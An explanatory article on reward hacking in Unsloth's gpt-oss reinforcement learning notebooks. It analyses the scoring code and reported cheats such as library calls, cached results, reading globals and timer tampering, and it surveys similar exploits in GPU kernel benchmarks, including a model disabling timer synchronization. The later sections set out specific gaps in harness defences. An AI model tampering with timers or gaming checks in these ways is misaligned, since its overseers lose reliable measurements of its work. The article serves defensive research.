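# Unsloth's gpt-oss reinforcement learning notebooks and what they report about reward hacking

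## What the notebooks train gpt-oss to do

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a piece of code called the reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In September 2025 Unsloth, a company that makes open-source software for fine-tuning language models, released a free notebook (a document of runnable code) that uses this method to train gpt-oss-20b to write fast matrix multiplication code. OpenAI had published the model's weights the month before. A second notebook, which OpenAI hosts as an official example, uses Unsloth's software to train the same model to write strategies for the puzzle game 2048.

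A computer can score both tasks without a human judge. This makes them convenient for training, but it also means the model can earn reward through any exploit the scoring code doesn't detect. Unsloth's *RL Reward Hacking* reports that the model called outside libraries, stored old results, looked up answers elsewhere in the program and edited the timer. These are examples of reward hacking, which means gaining reward through an exploit without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Which exploits earn reward and which fixes work depend on the setup.

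Unsloth's page *gpt-oss Reinforcement Learning* describes the aims and hardware of the matrix multiplication notebook. The code, settings and scores come from Charles Low's notes, *Han 2025*, which reproduce most of that notebook. Unsloth's *Tutorial* prints the prompt, reward functions and settings for the 2048 notebook. OpenAI presents the 2048 notebook as its own in *Reinforcement Learning example*, an addition to the model's download page.

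### The model, the adapter and the hardware

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and uses about 3.6 billion of them to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download and modify it. OpenAI stores most of the weights at about four bits each, so the download is 12.8 GiB and the model runs in 16 GB of memory. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the user sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Both notebooks set it to low, which saves time but makes the model less capable. On competitive programming problems without tools, OpenAI measured a rating of 1366 at low effort and 2230 at high.

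Training all 20.9 billion parameters would need far more memory than free hardware offers. Both notebooks therefore load the model in 4-bit form, freeze it, and train a small add-on with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each large weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is 4 here. For example, the matrix that computes attention queries in each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 × 4,096 entries, about 11.8 million, while its rank-4 adapter has 27,904. According to Unsloth, the whole training run then fits on a graphics processor with 15 GB of memory, which Google offers free through Colab.

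The training data is a single prompt copied 1,000 times. At each step the model answers it twice, within a limit of 768 tokens for prompt, reasoning and code together. The matrix multiplication notebook runs for 100 steps and the 2048 notebook for 1,000, so the model writes about 200 functions in the first and 2,000 in the second. Neither configuration includes other prompts for evaluation.

A hundred steps is short by Unsloth's own standard. Its *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Guide* advises waiting at least 300 steps for the reward to rise, although it also mentions that a different model, Phi-4, showed clear results after 100. Low notes that the free processor, an older one called the T4, might take five minutes for one generation. At that rate, 100 steps would take about eight hours if the five minutes cover both answers in a step, or about seventeen if they cover only one. The notebook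 is best read as a demonstration that a user can extend, and its code includes a commented-out option for a full pass through the data.

### Scoring a matrix multiplication function

In both notebooks, the model writes a Python function instead of multiplying matrices or making moves in the game itself. The harness (the code that runs, checks and times what the model wrote) extracts the function from the reply, executes it and passes the results to the reward functions.

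The prompt asks for a new fast matrix multiplication function in native Python only, and the harness passes that function two matrices as ordinary Python lists of numbers. Unsloth calls these functions "kernels", and its newsletter refers to "faster GPU kernels", but they are not kernels in the usual programming sense of small, heavily optimized routines that mostly run on a graphics processor. Their speed is compared with that of the multiplication routine in NumPy, a numerical library. NumPy's compiled code is far faster than plain Python on all but small matrices, so "faster" can only mean faster than other plain Python.

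There may not be much room even for that. Low's notes include a sample answer from gpt-oss-20b before training and, for comparison, a function by the larger model GPT-5. Both take the same main approach of rearranging the second matrix so that its columns become rows, then pairing up the numbers, multiplying and adding. Since gpt-oss-20b already used this standard trick before training, only finer tuning remains.

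Four reward functions score each answer, and the trainer adds up the scores. One penalizes imports from outside Python's standard library. The other three check whether the generated function works, whether its results are correct, and how fast it runs.

Under the first check, a reply that contains no usable function scores −2, code that fails to build into a function scores −0.5, and code that builds scores +1. The check does not call the function, so one that crashes when given real matrices still scores +1 here, then loses 2 points under the next check.

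To check correctness, the harness runs the function on two random matrices with sides of up to 128 and compares the result with NumPy's. It scores the largest error and the mean squared error from −3 to +3 each, for a maximum of +6. The top band for the largest error requires agreement to within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers when matrix entries are a few hundred. A correct function that adds its terms in a different order from NumPy can therefore fall one band lower and score +4 instead of +6.

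The speed check uses fresh matrices with sides of up to 256, which at full size require almost 17 million multiplications. The harness times the function and NumPy on the same matrices, takes the median of several trials (three by default), and divides the slower time by the faster. The score is that ratio divided by 100, positive if the function was faster than NumPy and negative if it was slower, clipped to between −10 and 10. A function twice as slow as NumPy scores −0.02, one 300 times as slow scores −3, and one at least 1,000 times as slow scores −10. A legitimate function will almost always have a negative speed score, and training can at most make it less negative. The exception is very small matrices, where NumPy's fixed overhead can outweigh its speed advantage.

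### Scoring a 2048 strategy

In 2048, a player slides numbered tiles around a grid. Equal tiles merge into their sum, a new tile (usually a 2) appears after every move, and the aim is to build a tile worth 2,048 before the grid fills up. The model writes a function that takes the current board and returns one of four letters for the direction of the next move. The harness then plays one whole game, calling the function for each move, with no further input from the model.

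Unsloth scores each strategy with three reward functions, one of which is again a check on imports. Adding them up for the possible outcomes of a function that respects the import rule gives these totals:

| Outcome | Builds? | Import check | Game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No function in the reply | −2 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Function crashes during the game | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Game exceeds the time limit | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
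| Game ends without a 2,048 tile | +1 | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Function reaches 2,048 | +1 | +1 | +20 | +22 |

The +20 reward is for winning an easier game than standard 2048. The reward function runs each strategy on a 6 by 6 board instead of the usual 4 by 4, and having 36 cells instead of 16 leaves much more room before the board fills up. Winning under this reward therefore doesn't show that a model's strategies would win the standard game. The prompt doesn't state the board size, so a strategy that assumes a 4 by 4 board would ignore more than half the cells. Unsloth suggests starting with smaller boards if a run fails to improve, but with the target fixed at 2,048, this would make the task harder.

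The tutorial's example also limits each game to two seconds. New tiles are worth 2.2 on average, so a board needs roughly 930 moves before its tiles can add up to 2,048. That leaves about two milliseconds per move, including the harness's own work, which is too little for strategies that search many moves ahead. The reward can therefore favour only simple rules of thumb.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

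Both notebooks train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. Older methods train a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, so that training can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops the second model and compares several answers to the same prompt with each other. The notebooks use the version in TRL, a training library from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation describes a training step as follows.

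1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt.
2. The reward functions score each answer, and the trainer adds the scores into one reward $r_i$ per answer.
3. The trainer computes each answer's advantage, its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The trainer adjusts the adapter so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the advantage.

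GRPO can also include a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Hugging Face leaves it off by default and neither notebook turns it on, so the reward alone steers the training. (In September 2025 Unsloth labelled the matrix multiplication notebook "GSPO", a variant that weighs whole answers and not single tokens, but the configuration in Low's notes does not select it.)

Hugging Face's default is eight answers per prompt, and the notebooks use two, which simplifies the formula drastically. Suppose the better answer beats the worse by a margin $d$. The mean lies halfway between them, so the two rewards differ from it by $+d/2$ and $-d/2$. The standard deviation, in the sample form that divides by $G-1$, is

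$$\sqrt{\frac{(d/2)^2 + (d/2)^2}{2-1}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the advantages are

$$A = \pm\frac{d/2}{d/\sqrt{2}} = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx \pm 0.71$$

The margin $d$ cancels out. The trainer uses the sample form of the standard deviation. A 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* calls PyTorch's standard deviation function with its default setting, which divides by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ would give ±1 and change nothing else of substance. The code also adds 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this only matters for very small margins. At $d = 0.02$ the advantages are still ±0.70, and at $d = 0.0001$ they shrink to about ±0.29.

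With two answers, then, training depends on which one scored higher and hardly at all on the size of the gap. In 2048, a strategy that wins (+22) against one that loses (+4) is reinforced as strongly as a strategy that loses (+4) against one that runs out of time (+1). The large bonus for winning matters only when it determines which total is higher. A bad answer can also be reinforced, since a function that crashes gets an advantage of +0.71 if the other reply contained no function.

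GRPO needs at least two answers per prompt. A comment in both configurations suggests lowering the number if memory runs out, but a single answer's reward equals the group mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and the model learns nothing. A note beside this setting in Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* reads "Must be > 2", which may refer to the number of prompts. If it referred to the number of answers, it would rule out Unsloth's own notebooks, which use two, and the derivation gives no reason for such a limit. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), *It Takes Two* found that GRPO with two answers matched or beat GRPO with sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks, because the method works mainly by contrasting better answers with worse ones.

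When the two answers in a pair tie, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that step. This will happen often in 2048, because every strategy that finishes its game without a 2,048 tile scores exactly +4, whether it came close or failed at once. Until the model happens to write a winning strategy, the reward can teach it to produce code that runs, but not to play better. In the matrix multiplication notebook, the speed score is based on measured time, so two functions almost never tie unless both hit the −10 floor. If two equally good functions are measured at 300 and 303 times slower than NumPy, their totals differ by 0.03 and the advantages are again about ±0.70. The model is then trained to favor one function because of random timing variation, almost as strongly as it would be for a real improvement.

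## The cheats Unsloth reports, and why training rewards them

When comparing two answers, the trainer reinforces the one with the higher total score, however the model earned it. An exploit therefore becomes more common if it outscores legitimate code. All four exploits that Unsloth reports from the matrix multiplication notebook can do this, although one of them, calling an outside library, would be sensible programming in most other settings.

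### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Unsloth's definition of reward hacking, earning reward through an exploit without doing the task, leaves the reader to decide what the task is. The first formal definition, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, requires writing the task down as a second reward function. One function is the proxy, which training uses. The other is the true reward, which scores what the designer wants. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward earned by a policy $\pi$, meaning a model's way of choosing its outputs. The two functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

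$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score but makes the real result worse. In the notebook, $\pi$ could be a model that writes functions without cheating, and $\pi'$ a model that writes slower functions and edits the timer.

This is a very strict test. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a policy can be any random mixture of behaviours, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. For example, suppose a model can write three functions with true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. The proxy ranks the functions correctly, but a model that always writes the middle one gets a proxy reward of 9 and a true reward of 1, while a model that writes the worst or the best with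 equal probability averages 5 on both. The first model therefore scores higher on the proxy despite having a lower true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the theorem, in which safe proxies exist for finite sets of policies under a mild condition. But a language model samples its answers at random, so it is closer to the unrestricted case, even though a small adapter cannot produce every possible mixture of policies. By this standard almost any practical reward function is hackable, so it is more useful to ask which exploits a model finds.

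*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, under which training has led to reward hacking only if the true reward ends up below what the base policy achieved. Suppose gpt-oss-20b writes the same functions as before training but adds code that falsifies the time. This is not reward hacking relative to the untrained model, because the functions' real speed has not dropped. It is reward hacking under Unsloth's wording, because the reward rose without any faster multiplication.

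Editing the timer also belongs to a narrower category, reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use this term for interference with the process that produces the reward. They exclude "gaming", where the process runs as designed but the model exploits something the process fails to measure. Tampering can change the reward function or corrupt the information that goes into it. Editing the timer corrupts the information, since the formula for the speed score stays the same but the time that goes into it is false. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle detect and penalize tampering.

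Everitt and colleagues point out that a system can tamper with its reward when it acts in the same environment that computes the reward. They thought the systems of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. In the notebook, tampering requires very little capability because the harness runs the model's Python code in the same process as the clock.

### The four cheats

Unsloth classifies the **library call** as "laziness". The function passes its matrices to a numerical library, NumPy or Torch, whose compiled code multiplies them.

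With **result caching**, the function stores a product and returns it when given the same matrices again. This works because all the timing trials use the same matrices. With the default of three trials, only the first computes the product and the other two look it up, so the median time is that of a lookup.

A function can also read **global variables** if the harness does not isolate it from the rest of the program. If the harness has already computed the right product to check the answer, the function can find and return it. This cheat would not work on the code in *Han 2025*, which computes the reference product only after the generated function has returned and keeps it in a local variable. Unsloth presumably saw the cheat in a different version. With access to global variables, a function could also call NumPy without an import statement, because the notebook has already loaded it as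 `np`.

**Timer tampering** falsifies the clock readings that the harness takes before and after the function runs. Both readings come from Python's `time` module, and other code in the same process can replace the module's clock function. Unsloth describes an edit that makes the measured time zero.

The prompt's only rule about method is to use native Python code. The cheats compare as follows:

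| Cheat | Is the product correct? | Does it break the prompt's rule? | Is the measurement sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library call | Yes | Yes | Yes, the function really is that fast |
| Result caching | Yes, if the matrices match the stored ones | No | The clock is right, but it times a lookup |
| Reading global variables | Yes | No | No, the check compares the reference answer with itself |
| Timer tampering | Yes, if the function still multiplies | No | No, the clock is wrong |

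Checking the product catches none of the four cheats, and three of them break no instruction in the prompt.

The library call does break a rule, but it is the hardest cheat to condemn, because a programmer who needs a fast matrix product should normally call NumPy. Under the formal definition, whether the call counts as reward hacking depends on the true reward. If the true reward is for the fastest correct product by any means, the call improves both the proxy and the true reward. If it is for the fastest function in plain Python, the call fails the task but still gets a high score. The rule limits where the fast code may come from. It still allows some compiled code, since `sum` and `zip`, which gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 both used in their sample answers, run as compiled code in standard Python. The prompt is the model's only source for this rule.

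Caching is a milder version of the same problem because, unlike a false clock, it helps any program that repeats a calculation. But the harness repeats the multiplication only to get a steadier measurement.

### How the scores compare

Suppose, for illustration, that NumPy takes 1 millisecond for a pair of matrices, an honest Python function takes 300 milliseconds, and a function that calls NumPy takes 5 milliseconds, most of it spent converting lists into NumPy's format. The scoring rules come from *Han 2025*, without the import check or any other protection against cheating.

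| Function | Measured time | Builds | Correct | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Python | 300 ms | +1 | +6 | −3 | 4 |
| Library call | 5 ms | +1 | +6 | −0.05 | 6.95 |
| Honest Python with an edited timer | 0.001 ms | +1 | +6 | +10 | 17 |

The library call scores almost three points more than honest code, a gap that honest work can't close. Halving the running time to 150 milliseconds would raise the honest total to only 5.5, and matching the library call would require a function 60 times faster. An honest function can also lose two of its correctness points to rounding differences, leaving it with a total of 2, whereas a library call normally matches NumPy exactly.

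Returning a cached result can earn as much reward as editing the timer. If the lookup takes no more than a thousandth of a millisecond, the function appears 1,000 times faster than NumPy and earns the maximum reward of +10.

The notebook compares only two answers at a time, so a cheat that beats an honest answer gets the same reinforcement whether it scored 6.95 or 17. But the edited timer also beats the library call when the two are compared. Over many steps, training would push the model from honest code towards the library call and then towards the timer, if the model tries each often enough.

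To collect the full bonus and reach a total of 17, the model also has to edit the timer so that its function's measured time shrinks relative to NumPy's. If the elapsed time is exactly zero, this version of the code hits an uncaught division by zero and the training run stops. The correctness check calls each function before the speed check times NumPy, so a false clock that stays in place would also time NumPy and the competing answer. If that clock advances by the same amount at every reading, all functions appear exactly as fast as NumPy, every correct answer totals 6.99, and the pair ties.

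### What Unsloth publishes about the cheats

Unsloth's documentation contains only one sentence of evidence for all this. In it, Unsloth reports seeing the model edit the timing function, use other libraries, cache results and "outright cheat". The more specific descriptions, including the search through global variables, come from a list of common examples of reward hacking. "Outright cheat" probably refers to that search, but the documentation doesn't make this explicit.

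Unsloth does not publish how often each cheat occurred, any transcripts, or the training step at which each one appeared. Without the steps, readers can't tell whether the model learned a cheat during training or already used it. Even before this training, the model might well call NumPy, since most human programmers do. GRPO can only reinforce what the model tries, and a cheat that the model writes once in a hundred answers would turn up about twice among the roughly 200 functions of the published run. Either the cheats were fairly common from the start, or Unsloth saw them over longer or repeated runs.

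Unsloth reports no cheating for 2048 and describes only preventive measures, such as the import check and a recommendation to test strategies on several random seeds. Some of the exploits would also gain less there, because a strategy gets no extra reward for speed if its game finishes within the time limit.

Some independent evidence suggests that gpt-oss-20b learns exploits readily. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes fine-tuning several models on 371 examples of cheating in coding problems, covering 13 types of exploit, and testing them on 13 other types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, gpt-oss-20b and the larger Qwen 3 32B both found about 35%. Without that instruction, gpt-oss-20b still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. This makes Unsloth's account more plausible, but EleutherAI had first taught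 the model to cheat by example. Its attempts to produce the behaviour through reinforcement learning alone, mostly with smaller Qwen models, made slow progress at best. The exploits in those attempts were often harder to find than importing NumPy.

### The same exploits in GPU kernel training

Teams that train models to write real GPU kernels have published much more detail about cheating, and they report counterparts to all four of Unsloth's cheats. Many of these projects use KernelBench, a benchmark in which the model has to speed up programs written in PyTorch, which Unsloth calls Torch.

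The best-documented timing exploit comes from *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A graphics processor can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, and KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. The model learned to move its work to additional streams, so the timer stopped before the work was done. In the initial implementation, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) did this, producing an overall speed-up of 18 times that was entirely false. After fixing the measurement, Li and colleagues reported an average speed-up of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42. The exploit is on the border between gaming and tampering, because the model avoided the timer without altering it.

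METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported a clearer case of tampering in June 2025. When asked to write a fast kernel, OpenAI's model o3 disabled the synchronization step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. The same solution also used a cheat similar to the global variable one that Unsloth reports. It searched the scorer's call stack (the chain of functions running at that moment) for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. METR was testing a finished model, so this kind of behaviour can persist after training.

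How often o3 or any other model cheats depends heavily on the task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reruns an exercise in which the model must speed up a training script and end up with nearly the same weights. The model can cheat by copying the existing weights and skipping the training. METR reported cheating in almost 100% of attempts at this exercise, which was chosen for the rerun as the most hackable one. A rate from one task is therefore weak evidence about another, and it can't supply what is missing from Unsloth's account.

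Stored answers also helped models on KernelBench. Li and colleagues found programs that cached results by memory address. If a new input had the same address as an old one, the program returned the old output. That output was wrong, but the correctness check tolerated small differences, so a few cases passed. Caching would work better in Unsloth's harness, where the stored product would be right because every timing trial passes the same two lists to the function. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes another leak. KernelBench ran the reference program just before the model's kernel, and the kernel's output could be placed in memory that still held the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the result could then pass. The team fixed this by running the model's kernel first.

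The library call is the most common exploit in this literature. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model often submitted a copy of the PyTorch reference code. Copying earned 0.3 points for correctness and 1 point for matching the reference's speed, while an incorrect kernel earned nothing. Sometimes the model wrote a broken kernel and added a fallback that called PyTorch when the kernel failed.

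Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, identified six types of hack in a much stronger model, and all six fake or skip the custom kernel:

- calling the standard operator directly
- passing its result through a kernel that only copies it
- adding kernels that change nothing, for example by adding zero
- running a kernel and discarding its output
- placing the kernel in a branch that never runs
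- defining a kernel and never calling it

None of these cheats involves the timer. In this setup, a correct program that ran as fast as code from PyTorch's standard compiler scored about 0.55 out of 1, and an incorrect one scored 0. A disguised call to existing code was therefore a safe way to earn a moderate reward.

Baronio and colleagues also explain how a rare hack can take over a training run. When a task is too hard for the model, the hacked kernel may be the only one in its group with a positive score, and normalization then gives it a very large advantage. If one answer in a group of $G$ scores above zero and the rest score zero, its advantage is

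$$A = \frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G}}$$

whatever the score was. With the 16 answers per task that they used in single-turn training, this is 3.75. With Unsloth's two answers it is 0.71, so a single hack can't dominate a training step in the same way. Unsloth's task is also different in that gpt-oss-20b can already write correct functions. What it can't write honestly is a function that approaches NumPy's speed, and the cheats supply exactly that.

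Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which still cheated, but more subtly. It wrote kernels for the easy operations and left the computationally demanding ones to PyTorch, so they gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators.

Li and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt would not be enough to stop the timing exploit, so they made the timer wait for all streams. They also added three general defences. The first is a second model that inspects the code whenever the reward jumps. The second is a growing database of known hacks, which that model consults. The third limits normalized rewards to between −1.5 and 1.5, so that no single success, legitimate or not, changes the model too much. That limit would reduce an advantage of 3.75 to 1.5, but it would have no effect in Unsloth's notebook, where the advantages never exceed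 0.71.

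## What each countermeasure stops and what it leaves open

Unsloth pairs each of the four cheats with a countermeasure. In the code that *Han 2025* reproduces, these countermeasures work well against ordinary library calls and searches through the notebook's variables, but a model could still cheat by reusing stored results or falsifying the clock.

### The import check and its penalty

The import check lists the modules that the generated code imports and passes the code only if they all belong to Python's standard library. Importing `math` passes and importing NumPy fails, which targets the library call. In the 2048 notebook, Unsloth gives +1 for a pass and −20 for a failure. *Han 2025* lists a reward function with the same name, `no_cheating`, for the matrix multiplication notebook but does not give its values. If they are the same, the totals from the earlier example, with an honest function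 300 times slower than NumPy, change as follows:

| Function | Total without the check | Import check | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Python | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| Library call | 6.95 | −20 | −13.05 |
| Honest Python with an edited timer | 17 | +1 | 18 |

The honest function now beats the library call. The edited timer gains a point, because Python's `time` module is part of the standard library.

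With two answers per prompt, the size of the penalty matters only when it changes which answer ranks higher. Any score below −1.95 for a forbidden import would rank this library call behind this honest function and give the same advantages of ±0.71 as −20 does. A larger penalty matters when the other answer has failed. A reply with no function totals −3 under the 2048 notebook's values. If the penalty were only −5, the library call would total 1.95, and training would reinforce it over the reply with no function. At −20, the library call totals −13.05, so it loses to that reply but still beats a function that is badly wrong and at least 1,000 times slower than NumPy, which totals −14.

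If both answers in a pair call NumPy, both lose 20 points, so the penalty cancels out and the trainer reinforces whichever call ran faster. If 90% of the model's answers call NumPy, an answer that calls it is paired with one that doesn't only one time in ten, and the penalty has no effect the other nine times. In a group of eight, Hugging Face's default, at least one of the other seven answers would avoid NumPy about 52% of the time. The penalty therefore works best while the cheat is still rare, and larger groups help once it is common.

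The check also allows standard library modules that can load compiled code, inspect the running program or change other modules. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's benchmark for GPU kernels, describes submissions that carried precompiled machine code as encoded text and loaded it when the program ran. Some did this through `ctypes`, a standard Python module, so a check for non-standard imports would pass them. Such a program would hardly fit into the 768 tokens that gpt-oss-20b has here. Even so, Unsloth could forbid all imports in the matrix multiplication task with little downside, because neither of the sample answers in *Han 2025* uses any.

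### Emptying the global variables

When a Python function uses a name it does not define, Python looks the name up in a dictionary of global variables. In the notebook, that dictionary would include NumPy under the name `np`. The harness blocks access to those globals in two steps. It first runs the generated code with `exec`, supplying an empty dictionary of globals and a second dictionary to collect whatever the code defines. It then builds a new function from the original function's compiled body with `types.FunctionType`, again with empty globals.

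The new function can no longer look up notebook variables by name, including `np` and any stored reference answer. Rebuilding also discards default argument values, which Python programmers sometimes use to keep a cache between calls. It can break honest code too, because the function can't reach helper functions or imports written outside it. Unsloth asks the model to put all helpers inside the function in the 2048 prompt, but not in the matrix multiplication prompt.

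Unsloth also presents this step as the defence against timer tampering, but empty globals do not isolate a function from the rest of the program, because Python's built-in functions remain available. According to the `exec` documentation, quoted on Python's bug tracker (2016), Python inserts a reference to the built-ins whenever the globals dictionary lacks one. In the same situation, `types.FunctionType` used to leave a function with almost no built-ins. *Improve the C code for calling Python code* (Stinner, 2021) describes a change, adopted in Python 3.10, that makes the function inherit the current built-ins, as `exec` does.

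The notebook depends on the newer behaviour, since both sample answers call `sum` and `zip` and would crash without built-ins. But the built-ins also include the function behind Python's `import` statement, so a function with empty globals can still import any installed module. In the version in *Han 2025*, a missing global causes an error when the function runs, but an import inside the function succeeds, and only the import check penalizes it. A comment in Unsloth's tutorial that the locked-down function "errors if globals / imports are used" is therefore correct only about globals for this version.

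Neither measure stops the function from altering the clock. The function and the harness run in the same process, so they share one copy of the `time` module. The check allows the function to import `time`, and any change made to the module remains after the function returns.

Python's developers tried to build this kind of boundary in Python 2, with a framework for running untrusted code in a restricted environment within the same program. According to the documentation, *Restricted Execution*, they preferred this name to "safe-Python" because "true safety is hard to define". They disabled the framework in version 2.3 because of security holes they could not readily fix.

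### Hardware cache and stored results

To stop the model from using cached data, Unsloth recommends "wiping the cache with a large fake matrix". This conflates two things that programmers call a cache. One is the processor's hardware cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and can speed up a second pass over the same matrices, whatever code the model wrote. The other is a stored result, an ordinary Python object that the generated function has saved.

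Before every trial, the harness clears the processor's cache by flipping one bit in each byte of a 2 GB array, which is far larger than the cache, so that trials start from similar conditions. This does not remove a stored product, which sits in main memory outside that array. Fetching the product may take a fraction of a microsecond longer as a result, while computing it takes 300 milliseconds.

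To stop the function from reusing stored results, the harness would have to supply new matrices for every call or keep it from saving data between calls. The code in *Han 2025* does neither. It builds the function once per speed check and passes it the same two lists in all three trials. The function's dictionary of globals starts empty, but the function can write to it, so a product saved in the first trial is available in the second and third.

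Taking the median makes the problem worse. The median limits the effect of a single unusual measurement, but when a function stores its result, the unusual measurement comes from the one trial that did the computation. In the earlier example, one computation and two lookups earn the maximum speed score of +10. The mean would be 100 milliseconds, for a score of −1, which is still better than the −3 for computing the result every time.

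The harness already has most of what is needed to stop code from reusing a stored product. Its `loops` setting makes it time several calls in one trial, each with its own pair of matrices, but *Han 2025* leaves the setting at 1. With one trial, three loops and three newly generated pairs, storing a product would not help because no call would repeat an earlier one.

### Fresh inputs, unchecked outputs and time limits

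The harness generates new random matrices for each correctness check and each speed check, so the model can't write the answers into its code, and a product saved during the correctness check doesn't help in the speed check. Both functions in a pair get the same matrices, which makes the comparison fair in principle. But the harness copies only the outer list of each matrix, so the two functions share the rows. If the first function changes numbers in those rows, the second multiplies the altered matrices, and it can fail even if it is correct because the harness compares its product with the product of the originals.

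The larger gap is that the harness ignores what the function returns during timing and records errors there without scoring them. A function that crashed whenever a dimension exceeded 128, the limit in the correctness check, would always pass that check. It would crash in seven out of eight speed checks, where each of the three dimensions is random and can reach 256. Crashes take very little time, so they would raise the speed score from −3 to around zero, even if they came from an ordinary bug. Checking the product after each timed call, outside the timed interval, would prevent this.

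In the 2048 notebook, the harness picks a random seed for each pair of strategies, so the model can't learn the tile sequence of one game. But each strategy plays only one game, so a weak one may do well by luck. Unsloth advises testing on several seeds, which the reward function does not do.

The time limits, 30 seconds per timed multiplication and two seconds per 2048 game, keep a slow function from blocking the training run. They do not target any of the four cheats. In *Han 2025*, the limit does not cover the correctness check, so an endless loop there would halt training. Where the limit applies, it raises an error inside the generated function, and code that catches all errors can catch it and keep running.

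### Separating the clock from the code

Developers of GPU kernel benchmarks have faced the same weaknesses with stronger models. Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on the 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench and flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for cheating. Four exploits made up most of these:

| Exploit | Share of submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the problem requires | 6.4% | Tighter error limits |
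| Replacing timing functions | 3.3% | Comparing the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
| Moving work to a stream that the timer does not measure | 2.5% | A ban on additional streams |
| Returning stored outputs | 1.6% | Copying inputs to new memory addresses, and code review by a language model |

Lin and colleagues treat the two kinds of cache separately. Their harness overwrites a 256 MB buffer before every timed run to clear the graphics processor's hardware cache. It also copies the inputs to new addresses, so that a program can't use an old address to find a stored output. A program could still recognize the same numbers at a new address, and they rely on the language model's review to catch that. Generating new matrices for every call would be a simpler defence in Unsloth's notebook.

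Each submission runs in its own subprocess, so it can't interfere with later ones. It can apparently still replace the timing functions, since the harness has to check for this. The 14.5% covers only detected cheats, and Lin and colleagues do not estimate how many they missed. Because new exploits keep appearing, people review every solution before it becomes a baseline for scoring. The ban on additional streams also rules out some legitimate optimizations.

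*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) runs its timing program and accuracy test in separate processes from the generated kernel, so the kernel cannot tamper with the clock. The benchmark has 31 tasks in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels. It installs each kernel in a complete AI framework and measures the time between sending a request and receiving the response. Work hidden on another stream still delays the response, and an outdated stored result would disturb the many later calculations that depend on it.

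The argument is convincing for the clock, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how often models tried to cheat or whether any succeeded. They found that passing unit tests is a poor guide to real performance. On average, the models passed all unit tests in 43% of tasks, but also met the standards for accuracy and speed in only 19%. The failures they describe came from ordinary programming faults.

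Unsloth's task would be much easier to separate in this way. The harness could send two new matrices to another process, time the reply from outside and check every product. This would protect the clock and the reference answer, and the new matrices would make stored results useless. Transferring the matrices would add some time to each measurement, and the setup would still not block library calls.

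### Checking who did the work

To catch a library call, a harness has to check how the program produced its result. The harness in *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records which Triton kernels execute while the program runs and marks the answer incorrect if none do. This catches programs that define a kernel but never run it, leaving the calculation to PyTorch.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without this check, keeping the other settings the same, and used the check when evaluating both versions. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the PyTorch reference stopped improving after about 50 steps without the check, but kept rising and ended higher with it. This is direct evidence that a countermeasure can improve honest performance; Unsloth publishes no comparable test. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check, the rate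 of cheating fell from about 20% to about 3%, though these figures may leave out cheats that the check can't detect.

A single trivial kernel is enough to pass. Liu and colleagues found that models often wrote a kernel for a minor step and left the main calculation to PyTorch. In one example, the generated kernel accounted for 0.014% of the time spent on the graphics processor. They therefore added the generated kernels' share of that time to the reward:

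$$R = C + C \cdot \text{speedup} + C \cdot \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

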